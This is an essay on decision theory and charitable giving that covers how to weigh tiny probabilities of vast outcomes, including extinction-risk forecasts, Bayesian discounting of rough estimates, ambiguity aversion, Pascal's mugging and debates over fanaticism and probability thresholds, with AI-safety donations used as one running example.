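In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament on how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. They recruited experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median superforecaster put the chance at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Participants debated for months and could win money for persuading others, but the two groups still disagreed. When the organisers later scored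 the short-term questions, the groups had done about equally well, so we can't tell from their records which group to believe about extinction. Individual estimates differ even more than the medians, and run from about 1% to 50% in two collections, from 2008 and 2020, cited by Greaves and MacAskill.

Those are all estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but a donor needs to know how likely a project is to prevent one, which usually means multiplying several guesses. A commenter on Lewis's post describes doing this with five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were ten times too high, the answer would be 100,000 times too high. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, but the answer would still typically be wrong by a factor of about 170. Correcting Lewis's figures for crossing the road changed the break-even loss only about ninefold, and looking both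 ways remained worthwhile.

### When to take a tiny probability at face value

A smaller probability can have better evidence behind it than a larger one. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, finding the remaining large asteroids would lower the risk of extinction by about one in 300 billion, while spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower it by one in 100,000. The asteroid figure is three million times smaller, but astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters, whereas the AI figure is a judgement.

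A commenter on Lewis's post, apparently the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, argues that this difference matters more than the size of the number. Voting seems equally worthwhile whether an election affects a million people or a trillion, as long as the chance of casting the deciding vote falls only in proportion to the number of people affected. If good astronomical models showed that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, we should use that number as it stands. The commenter would be suspicious only of tiny probabilities that people have more or less made up, which could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

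Taking a probability at face value can count against a project. The extra asteroid search fails the cost-benefit test for people alive today because its tiny probability is credible. The asteroid figure is also partly a guess. Greaves and MacAskill assume that one in 100 impacts by the largest asteroids would end humanity, but there is no record of such an impact on a world with farms and cities. Most probabilities combine counting and guessing, so the proposal works better as a matter of degree.

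Another commenter suggests a psychological reason for distrusting invented numbers. Con artists could easily exploit anyone who acted on every story with a large enough payoff, so people may have learned to reject such stories without doing the calculation.

Lewis agrees that poor evidence matters, but thinks it should change the estimated probability rather than the rule for using it. Someone who finds predictions of an AI disaster outlandish might reasonably cut the estimate by several orders of magnitude. They should then treat the lower figure like any other probability, because refusing to act on it due to its uncertainty would count the same doubt twice.

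GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that when two actions have the same adjusted probability of success, people should hesitate more over the one based on much shakier reasoning, rather than simply act on the adjusted number. For a single choice that can't wait, Lewis seems to be right, since the probability already includes the doubt. But if there is time to investigate, the shakiness of the reasoning matters, because a month's research might change a guessed probability a hundredfold but would hardly change the odds of a coin toss.

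Doubt alone doesn't lower an estimate, however. Suppose someone's middle guess is one in a million, but they think the true figure is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. The average is about one in 200,000, five times the middle guess. A sceptic needs a reason to think the figure is too high, and there often is one. A third commenter describes a debate in which one minute of criticism lowers a claim's probability from 1% to 0.1%, another minute lowers it to 0.01%, and the critic has five equally good objections left. The audience shouldn't stop at 0.01% just because time has run out. If each remaining objection would cut the figure tenfold, their estimate should already be around one in a billion.

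Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge that their numbers are arbitrary by asking how low the numbers would have to be for mosquito nets to save more lives per dollar. Suppose only $10^{14}$ people are still to come, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that chance. Then $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives on average, while $100 spent on mosquito nets would save 0.025. They consider that combination of figures unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious. This is a better defence than insisting on a single estimate, though deciding which figures are unreasonable is also a judgement.

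### Why a huge, rough estimate can shrink

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a more systematic reason for lowering rough estimates. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, and rightly, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional.

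The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Karnofsky recommends something similar for charities. Before looking at a particular estimate, a donor has some idea of how much good gifts usually do, which statisticians call a prior. Karnofsky says the donor should combine the prior with the estimate and give more weight to whichever is more precise.

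If both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the updated average is

$$\frac{\dfrac{m}{s^2} + \dfrac{E}{e^2}}{\dfrac{1}{s^2} + \dfrac{1}{e^2}}$$

where $m$ is the prior average, $s$ is the spread of the prior, $E$ is the new estimate and $e$ is the typical size of its error. Both $s$ and $e$ are standard deviations, so about two-thirds of values lie within one of them on either side of the average.

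Suppose a donor thinks that a $10,000 gift typically saves one life, with a standard deviation of one. At $4,000 per life, mosquito nets would save 2.5. If careful trials leave an error of only 0.5, the updated figure is

$$\frac{1 + 2.5/0.25}{1 + 1/0.25} = 2.2 \text{ lives.}$$

Another charity claims that the same gift would save 1,000 lives, but the estimate is so rough that its error is also 1,000. The updated figure is

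$$\frac{1 + 1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000}{1 + 1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.001 \text{ lives.}$$

The claim has hardly changed the donor's starting estimate of one life, so the nets are the better choice even though the rival's claim is 400 times larger.

Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to Pascal's mugging. If the prior average is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and both the promised benefit and its error are $X$, the updated value is $X/(X^2+1)$. A promise of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a promise of a million about a millionth, so the mugger makes the offer less attractive by promising more. By contrast, someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that the promise is worthless may think this is very cautious, but they still value a promise of a million at 100.

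The promise loses value because Karnofsky assumes that the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 while the claim rose from 10 to 1,000, the updated value would rise from 0.1 to almost 10. So a large claim, such as the case for funding asteroid tracking, can still have a high updated value if the evidence for it is good.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, says that the argument targets the use of unadjusted estimates. It doesn't reject expected value as a goal. Karnofsky doubts that people can usually write down a good prior, and relies partly on judgement. He wants more evidence when someone asks more of him, and gives more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated arguments support. He claims that charities that work to prevent extinction need a better case than "any chance is enough", but not that the formula rules them all out.

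### How the assumed distribution changes the answer

Normal distributions give extreme values almost no probability. A donor who expects a $10,000 gift to save one life, with a standard deviation of one, is in effect putting the chance of saving more than 11 lives below one in 100 billion trillion. Yet some vaccination programmes in poor countries have saved lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities do in rich ones. A donor whose normal prior was based on charities in rich countries would have dismissed those programmes as impossible.

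The forum essay *on priors* suggests that a log-normal or Pareto distribution would be more reasonable. Both allow for many projects that do little good and a few that do an enormous amount. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve, so a project is as likely to be ten times better than typical as ten times worse.

This changes the result a great deal. Suppose the typical project does one unit of good and a standard deviation is a factor of ten. A new estimate for one project is a million units, with a typical error of a factor of 100. The same formula, applied to the logarithms, gives a median of about 16 units. The average is higher, at about 130, because the small chance of an extremely good project pulls it up. Before seeing the estimate, the donor would have expected about 14 units. The donor therefore discounts the estimate heavily but still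 expects about nine times as much good as before. With a normal prior and an error as large as the estimate itself, the donor's expectation would have barely changed.

The spread matters as well as the shape. David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's post, considered an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities doing such work. If the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, the figure is about $260. Barry thinks that much of the disagreement between GiveWell and another group of charity advisers is about this spread.

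Donors may also apply the discount twice. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI are deliberately cautious, so a donor who shrinks them as though they were raw guesses may be counting the same doubts again. Karnofsky gives a good reason to distrust rough claims of huge benefits, but the size of the discount depends on assumptions that are nearly as hard to check as the claims.

### Ellsberg's urns

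Some people would avoid a guessed probability even if it equalled a measured one. Daniel Ellsberg described a test of this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins a prize if it is a particular colour. Many people choose the 50–50 urn, whether the winning colour is red or black.

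No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn when betting on red seems to think that red is less than 50% likely in the other urn. If they also prefer the 50–50 urn when betting on black, they seem to think the same about black. But one of the two colours must come up, so the probabilities must add up to 100%. Economists call this preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

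In one common model of ambiguity aversion, people consider a range of possible probabilities and judge each option by the least favorable one. Suppose a donor thinks the chance that a gift to prevent extinction will work is somewhere between zero and one in a billion. This donor would judge the gift as if it had no chance of working, and so would give to mosquito nets instead, however high the stakes.

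Greaves and MacAskill reply that this donor should worry about how the world turns out rather than about their own effect on it, which can reverse the result. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and a project would remove a tenth of it, whatever it is. In the worst case, the project lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, a cut of two percentage points. Someone who used the midpoint of the range, 10.5%, would expect a cut of only about one point, so ambiguity aversion makes the project look almost twice as good.

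But the project in that example is certain to work. If it might do nothing, the worst case is a 20% risk with or without the project, and the nets are again the better choice, even for a donor who cares only about the state of the world. So Greaves and MacAskill's reply is most convincing when people understand the remedy better than the danger. Their own example is preparing for pandemics, and they see no reason to think this would make humanity's prospects more ambiguous.

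They also argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational, which they say is a fairly widespread view. The economist Howard Raiffa gave an argument for it in 1961. A person who can choose the winning colour could toss a fair coin to decide between red and black before drawing from the unknown urn. This would give them exactly a 50% chance of winning, however many balls of each colour the urn contained, so avoiding it seems pointless.

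Several philosophers disagree. Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve defended ambiguity aversion in 2018, as did H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley in 2019. A person who avoids the unknown urn may have no single probability for red or black, rather than believing that both are unlikely. Giving each colour 50% would imply knowledge the person lacks. Raiffa's coin works because the person can bet on either colour, but a donor usually has no such choice. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to support or oppose a doubtful pandemic treaty wouldn't make the treaty safe.

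That seems enough to make some ambiguity aversion reasonable, but not to justify always assuming the worst. A pedestrian on an unfamiliar road doesn't know the odds either, and would be foolish to refuse to look because looking might achieve nothing.

### When a precaution might backfire

Looking both ways almost never causes a crash. Seat belts sometimes injure people, but researchers who compare belted and unbelted people in crashes count those injuries too, so the measured reduction in risk already accounts for them. Nobody has a comparable record for a new treaty or a new field of research, so its supporters have to guess how often it would make things worse.

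Suppose a project has a one-in-100,000 chance of either preventing or causing a catastrophe. The table shows the chance of preventing it minus the chance of causing it.

| If the project is decisive, chance that it helps | Net change in the risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | Falls by 1 in 100,000 |
| 75% | Falls by 1 in 200,000 |
| 55% | Falls by 1 in 1 million |
| 50% | No change |
| 45% | Rises by 1 in 1 million |

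If the project costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, the top row works out to $12,500 per life, the same as the gift to AI safety. At 55%, the cost per life rises to $125,000, about 30 times the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. At 45%, the project causes more deaths than it prevents on average, and larger stakes would increase the net deaths.

Larger stakes usually make a small probability more worth acting on, but not when we can't tell whether acting would do good or harm. With $10^{24}$ future lives at stake, a project would look wonderful if it had a 50.001% chance of helping, given that it was decisive, and terrible if that chance were 49.999%. No evidence about an untried policy could be precise enough to distinguish the two.

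A commenter on Lewis's post turns this into a test by asking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. A mugger promises a vast reward for handing over a wallet, but an unseen stranger might be planning an even larger reward for refusing. Without evidence favoring one over the other, the promise is no reason to hand over the wallet. The commenter worries that early work on AI safety might also fail this test if advanced AI is still far off, because it could accidentally speed up the technology or send later researchers down the wrong path.

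Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They distinguish it from trivial choices, such as where to shop, which may change who is born centuries from now, though we can't tell whether the change will be good. People who work on AI safety are at least trying to make AI safer. That is a good reason to put the chance of helping above 50%, though it doesn't show how far above.

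Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without suspecting how much good science would later do. Greaves and MacAskill don't think this undermines expected value, because people can only act on what they know and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. But a medieval reformer who made that allowance still couldn't have known that it should count against the violence.

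A donor who is unsure whether a project would help or harm can pay for a study before funding it. If a $1 million study could reliably answer that question for a $1 billion project, it would be worth commissioning even if the project currently seemed equally likely to do either, because the donor would then fund the project only if the study found that it would help.

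## Whether some probabilities are too small to count

A donor could accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that a $10,000 gift to AI safety has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and still refuse to give on the grounds that nobody should act on a chance that small. Many people feel there must be some limit below which a probability can be ignored, but it is hard to find a good reason for one that doesn't also count against wearing a seat belt.

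### The mugger's offer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of Pascal's mugging in 2009, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had discussed the idea informally. A stranger in a dark alley asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with extra days of happy life. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with specific numbers. Pascal puts the chance that the stranger is honest at one in ten quadrillion, and the stranger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal values every day equally and thinks his wallet is worth one of them. The offer is therefore worth $10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100$ days to him, so he hands over the wallet.

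If Pascal had trusted the stranger less, the stranger could have made up for it with a larger promise. This would fail if Pascal's trust fell faster than the promise grew, as it does under Karnofsky's normal prior, but a reasonable person's trust might not fall that fast.

Fanaticism is the view that such a gamble is always worth taking if the prize is big enough. Write $(U, p)$ for a probability $p$ of getting utility $U$ and nothing otherwise, and $\succ$ for "is better than". Then for every utility $u$ and every probability $p > 0$, there is some finite $U$ such that

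$$(U, p) \succ (u, 1).$$

Anyone who maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility has to accept this, because any $U$ greater than $u/p$ will do.

Precautions are about losses, so the relevant view is negative fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any loss and any probability, however tiny, there is some other loss so bad that suffering the first for certain is better than risking the second at that probability. His example of an ordinary precaution is Kayla, who has a slight cough and misses her mother's birthday party to avoid any chance of giving her grandfather COVID-19. Her choice seems right even though the cough is probably an allergy.

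Kayla and a driver who wears a seat belt don't have to be fanatics, because fanaticism is a claim about every probability and each of them faces a particular loss at a particular probability. But someone who accepts their reasoning and rejects the mugger's needs to explain where the reasoning stops working.

### Thresholds from Bernoulli to Monton

Small-probability discounting is the rule of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter while thinking about a puzzle now called the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. A player who ignored probabilities below one in a million would count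 only the first 19 results and value the game at $19.

Later writers suggested thresholds. The Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000 in 1777, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it. The Marquis de Condorcet gave one in 144,768 for a similar reason. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel proposed one in a million for everyday life, which was about the chance that a Parisian would die in traffic on a given day. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), set his own threshold at one in two quadrillion and allowed that other people's might differ.

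The table shows how far someone would have to drive before the risk of death reached each threshold, at Greaves and MacAskill's rate of one in a million per 500 miles.

| Threshold | Distance |
|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 miles |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 3,450 miles |
| Borel, 1 in a million | 500 miles |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 0.4 millimetres |

Buffon and Borel based their thresholds on risks that people ignore, but people may ignore those risks because they can do little about them. A man of 56 has no easy way to avoid dying today, and Borel's Parisian could avoid traffic only by staying indoors. Someone maximizing expected value would also ignore a risk if every precaution were more trouble than it was worth. A driver on a short trip faces a much smaller risk but still puts on a seat belt, because it takes two seconds.

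Monton's threshold leaves the case for seat belts intact and lets Pascal refuse the mugger, at least while he thinks the chance that the mugger is honest is only one in ten quadrillion. It hardly affects the AI safety donor, since on Greaves and MacAskill's figures it would rule out only gifts of less than five cents. But it would rule out a $10,000 gift towards finding the remaining large asteroids, which has about a one-in-36-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction.

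### Cutting a journey into miles

Suppose a driver ignores risks below one in a million. Each mile carries a risk of about two in a billion, so a seat belt seems pointless when the driver considers each mile separately. After 500 miles without a belt, the driver has run a one-in-a-million risk, but would have worn one if they had considered those miles as a single journey. The same problem arises with good outcomes. A gift to a malaria charity may have a good chance of saving somebody, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving any particular child.

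Monton answers that people should judge repeated decisions together, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to work out how. A driver's lifetime risk of dying in a crash is far above any of the thresholds, so the driver should adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt for every mile. Standing rules also save effort, but here grouping the decisions determines whether the risk counts at all.

It isn't clear which acts should be grouped together when judging whether a risk is too small to count. In reply to a commenter, the essay's author accepts that someone who will only ever drive one mile might be fanatical to wear a seat belt. The commenter then asks about a person who both drives and cycles, with each lifetime risk just below the threshold. At Greaves and MacAskill's rates, that could be 300 miles by car and 20 by bicycle. The belt and the helmet might both be worth wearing if the two risks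 are judged together, even though neither is when they are judged separately. The author leans towards grouping all decisions that might kill the person. But almost everyone's lifetime risk of a fatal accident is well above one in a million, so every precaution against an accident would then count, and the threshold would rarely rule any out.

Another question is whose decisions should be grouped together. Suppose everyone on Earth can either accept a trivial inconvenience or run a one-in-a-million risk of something awful, and everyone's threshold for ignoring a risk is slightly higher than that. All eight billion people run the risk, and about 8,000 of them suffer the harm. The commenter points out that everyone may agree this is worse than eight billion small inconveniences, but nobody can criticise anyone else's choice without criticising their own. The author replies that the 8,000 were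 rational and unlucky, but would be much more inclined to group people's decisions if they could accept the inconvenience to protect somebody else. This is strange because it gives people more reason to protect a stranger than to protect themselves from the same harm.

The author groups donations together, treating a $10 gift as part of humanity's much larger effort to reduce existential risk. Another commenter objects that skipping a seat belt today may lead a driver to skip it tomorrow, whereas a typical donor has hardly any influence on other donors. Kosonen (2022) discusses this kind of grouping in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calling it collective difference-making, and says the approach has problems of its own.

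Grouping unlike outcomes also causes trouble. Suppose someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million can trade one sure unit of utility for a gamble with a one-in-1.5-million chance of ten million units and an equal chance of a single unit. Each prize alone is too unlikely to count. Grouped as one outcome, they have a probability of about 1.3 in a million and an average size of about five million units, so the gamble looks much better than the sure unit. The big prize now counts only because it was grouped with a trivial one, which did not make it any more likely.

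The essay therefore groups prizes only if they are similar in size, for example within a factor of ten. This works for that gamble but fails for one with two million equally likely prizes, each 100 times as large as the one before. No two prizes are similar enough to group, so the person ignores each one because its probability is only one in two million, even though one of them is certain to come up. The author admits to having no solution but doubts that any theory has a sensible answer. Expected value gives an answer, but the largest few prizes determine almost all of it.

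### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every way of handling such gambles has an unwelcome consequence. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, or about 0.998, and so on. After $n$ trades, the ticket gives $10^n$ years with probability $0.999^n$.

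Each trade seems worth making, because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 693 trades the chance is about a half, and after about 13,800 it is one in a million. After 50,000 it is less than one in $10^{21}$, and the person dies that night.

The argument has three steps.

1. Each ticket is better than the one before it.
2. If one ticket is better than another, and that one is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
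3. So the last ticket is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts the conclusion reckless, while others call this fanaticism. Someone who rejects step 1 is timid, because at some point they turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a very slight fall in the probability of winning. Someone who rejects step 2 has intransitive preferences. The particular numbers don't matter, since enough small reductions can take a probability from certainty to almost zero.

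A person who ignores chances below one in a million is timid at about the 13,809th trade, which takes the chance from just above that threshold to just below it. They would refuse that trade even if it multiplied the years by a trillion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests letting the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero as it nears the threshold. This makes the change less sudden, but saving one life at a chance just above the threshold is still better, on this view, than saving $10^{80}$ lives at a chance just below it. The essay calls this a feature of the view, and so accepts timidity.

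Discounting small probabilities also allows some gambles that seem almost as reckless as the ones it rules out. A person who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 would still give up any sure good for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

Kosonen's thesis examines how people who discount small probabilities can also fall into money pumps, which are sequences of choices that leave them sure to lose. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below one in a million and holds a ticket that gives a one-in-1,000 chance of £10 million, but only if a one-in-10,000 draw comes up first. Before the draw, the overall chance of winning is one in ten million, so the person ignores it and pays a penny to swap the ticket for a promise of £1,000 if the draw comes up. If it does, the ticket's chance of winning is now large enough to count, and the person pays again to swap back. Either way, they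 would have done better to keep the ticket. They could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan, but they would then have to turn down a trade that looks good when the time comes.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person would exchange any prize they had won in a St Petersburg game for another turn, because the game is worth more to them than any finite prize. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that a money pump can exploit this too. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which leads back to Pascal's original wager about God and eternal life.

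### People on a distant planet

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* is the most determined defence of that view. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. His own intuition is that the donor shouldn't fund the research if its chance of success is one in $10^{100}$, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results.

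His main argument uses stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Kosonen's essay gives a simplified version. Suppose someone on Earth can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet has a 10% chance of containing no happy lives and a 9% chance of containing each number from one to ten. The gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has none.

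| Total happy lives on both planets | Chance with the sure life | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better overall. Nobody on Earth can affect the other planet, so it seems the planet shouldn't affect which option is better here. If so, the gamble is better even when we leave the planet out. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-million chance of saving slightly more than a million lives, or any smaller chance of saving a larger number.

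Someone who prefers the sure life when they know the planet's population could switch to the gamble when they don't. But they would be choosing the gamble while knowing that, whatever they learned about the planet, they would wish they had chosen the sure life. Wilkinson makes this point with events in the ancient past and considers such a choice deeply irrational.

Russell replies that the principle about distant places contradicts stochastic dominance. Suppose Earth and the planet each have a St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes, and that a worse version of the game always gives one life fewer. Two worse games should be worse than two ordinary ones. But suppose a coin toss determines which place gets which prize in the worse games. On heads, Earth gets one life and the planet gets one less than twice the ordinary prize. On tails, they swap. Each place still has the correct odds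 for the worse game, but the total is always twice the ordinary prize, so the two worse games are just as good as the two ordinary ones.

Defenders of fanaticism can avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to gambles with a finite number of outcomes, or to gambles that don't depend on each other. Russell agrees that arguments for fanaticism still work with these restrictions, but says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. His reply is a stronger objection to the general principle than to the case in the table, which has only 11 possible results and no infinite values.

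Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, reaches a fanatical conclusion about rescues without using distant planets. A captain can either save one person on a small island for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving four people on a large one. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island. Each of the five people then has a 3-in-15 chance of rescue if the captain heads for the small island and a 4-in-15 chance if the captain heads for the large one, so all five should prefer the large island. Kowalczyk argues that learning who is where shouldn't change which choice is better. With enough people on the large island, the same argument favors heading there however small the chance of reaching it.

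This is a problem for people who would ignore a small chance of rescuing a crowd, because each member of the crowd still wants the higher chance. But once the captain knows who is on the small island, going to the large one means abandoning that person to almost certain death. Someone who thinks rescuing the trapped miner takes priority over a million tiny reductions in risk will reject Kowalczyk's last step.

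### Whether the same rule would stop drivers and voters

In 2018 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that rules which exclude mainstream longtermist projects, such as research on AI safety, also tend to exclude ordinary behaviour, such as wearing a seat belt, voting and making nuclear reactors safer. He also used reactors to answer the objection that people act on small probabilities only when doing so takes little work or money, since safer designs take a lot of both. The best existing reactors have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of core damage each year, and engineers have tried to reduce this to about one in ten million.

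We can test his claim with a threshold of one in a million. The table gives the chance that a single act makes the difference, and the chance that the act and similar ones together make the difference.

| Act | On its own | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt for one mile | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,000 over a lifetime of driving |
| Vote for president | 1 in 60 million | Decisive in a close election, if one side's supporters act together |
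| Safer reactor for one year | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 18,500 over 60 years |
| $10,000 for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion |
| $10,000 for the asteroid search | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 1 in 300 billion for the whole search |
| Paying Pascal's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 1.25 million if everyone on Earth paid a different one |

None of the acts passes the threshold on its own. When acts are grouped, seat belts, votes, reactors and AI safety pass, but the asteroid search and the mugger do not. This mostly supports Kokotajlo. A critic could exclude the AI gift by grouping only one person's acts, since someone who gave away $1 million over a lifetime would have only a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Seat belts would still pass, but voting would not, because someone who votes in 15 presidential elections has only about a one-in-4-million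 chance of deciding one. A critic who thinks people should vote for other reasons, such as civic duty, could accept that result.

The simplest kind of discounting ignores unlikely outcomes, but this doesn't exclude the AI gift. An AI catastrophe isn't unlikely enough to ignore if its probability is one in 1,000, and the gift makes a tiny difference to that much larger probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, says the same is true of voting and reducing extinction risk, so anyone who wants to rule them out must also ignore small differences in probability.

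He shows that this can leave a person certain to be worse off. Suppose the future is divided into a million equally likely cases, and someone always prefers a small sure benefit to a one-in-a-million change in the chance of something much better. They would accept an offer that adds one small benefit to every case but removes a million and one such benefits from a single case. If they get the same offer for each case in turn, they accept every time. Each case has then gained a million benefits and lost a million and one, so the person ends up one benefit worse off whichever case occurs.

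Another possible rule, bounded utility, puts an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so an enormous prize can't always make up for a tiny probability. Suppose preventing extinction can never count for more than saving some fixed number of lives. A $10,000 gift with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction is then better than spending the money on mosquito nets, which would save 2.5 lives, only if the limit is above 25 billion lives. A limit of ten billion would rule out the gift without changing the conclusions about seat belts, votes and reactors, so it is a counterexample to the strongest version of Kokotajlo's claim.

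Kokotajlo thinks it would be suspiciously convenient for the value of saving lives to level off at around the present population of the Earth. If it tailed off steadily instead, the value of voting would fall too. If every tenfold increase in lives saved were worth only five times as much, a one-in-60-million chance of saving 60 million people would be worth about 0.005 lives instead of one. The AI gift would still be worth about six million lives if $10^{24}$ future people were at stake, unless the value levelled off further.

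Tarsney adds that bounded utility can sometimes make the long shot look better. Suppose humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending soon, and otherwise has a future so good that its utility is almost at the limit. Saving 2.5 lives now would add almost no utility to that future, so it matters mainly in the one case out of 1,000 where humanity ends soon, and on average is worth only 0.0025 lives. The gift to AI safety is then better if the difference between extinction and a good future is worth more than 25 million lives. Bounded utility therefore rules out the gift only if the limit applies to the difference a donor makes, and not to how good the world is.

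A requirement for good evidence separates the cases differently, favouring seat belts and the asteroid search over the AI gift. Voting also passes, because polls support estimates of the chance of a tied election. Reactors are a less clear case. No design has run for ten million years, so engineers calculate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

So a critic can reject the AI gift for lack of evidence and still accept all of Kokotajlo's everyday examples. But this objection is to the estimate, and better evidence could overcome it. Kokotajlo accepts that if the true probabilities are many orders of magnitude lower than longtermists think, their projects no longer resemble ordinary behaviour. He regards that as a disagreement about facts rather than about how to treat small probabilities.

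### Refusing the mugger and accepting the long shot

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a one-in-$10^{16}$ chance of being honest and half have a one-in-$10^{20}$ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. The average chance is about one in $2 \times 10^{16}$. If Pascal guesses the higher figure and the mugger offers a reward with an apparent expected value of 1.5 wallets, its true expected value is only about 0.75 wallets. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise a far larger reward to reach the same apparent value, and the true value is about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes which offers he accepts but doesn't protect him from muggers in general.

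Kowalczyk also uses the possibility of error to explain why people hesitate. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, an average of 1.25 lives saved. If the expert's probability could be wrong by as little as one in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25 lives. A donor can reasonably doubt that the donation is better than saving one person for certain, even if fanaticism is true. But the middle of that range is still 1.25, so someone who simply maximises expected value would make the donation.

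In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek wants a rule that depends on more than probability. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for a few coins, she will let the children have it if snow is falling on Los Angeles at daybreak in exactly one week. Even if both offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's and refuse the mugger's. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it wouldn't change anyone's understanding of the world, whereas the mugger's magic would if it worked.

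Kaczmarek proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it could happen only under theories of the world that they hardly believe at all. He doesn't say they must, so a person may still pay the mugger. Martin Smith has proposed a similar rule, though Kaczmarek thinks it might let people ignore the warlord's offer as well.

This fits many people's reactions better than a numerical threshold does. It also counts several long-shot projects, because established science recognizes asteroids and pandemics as threats, however unlikely a particular disaster may be. An AI catastrophe would count for anyone who gives reasonable weight to a theory under which it could happen, even if a donor had only a tiny chance of preventing it.

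But the rule still needs a threshold for how little someone must believe a theory before ignoring its predictions. People could also divide one believable theory into many detailed versions, each too unlikely to count, just as a driver can divide a journey into miles. And the accepted picture of the world can be wrong. In the eighteenth century, many scientists dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, and most changed their minds only after thousands fell near the French town of L'Aigle in 1803. Before then, Kaczmarek's rule would have allowed a well-educated person to ignore the risk from asteroids.
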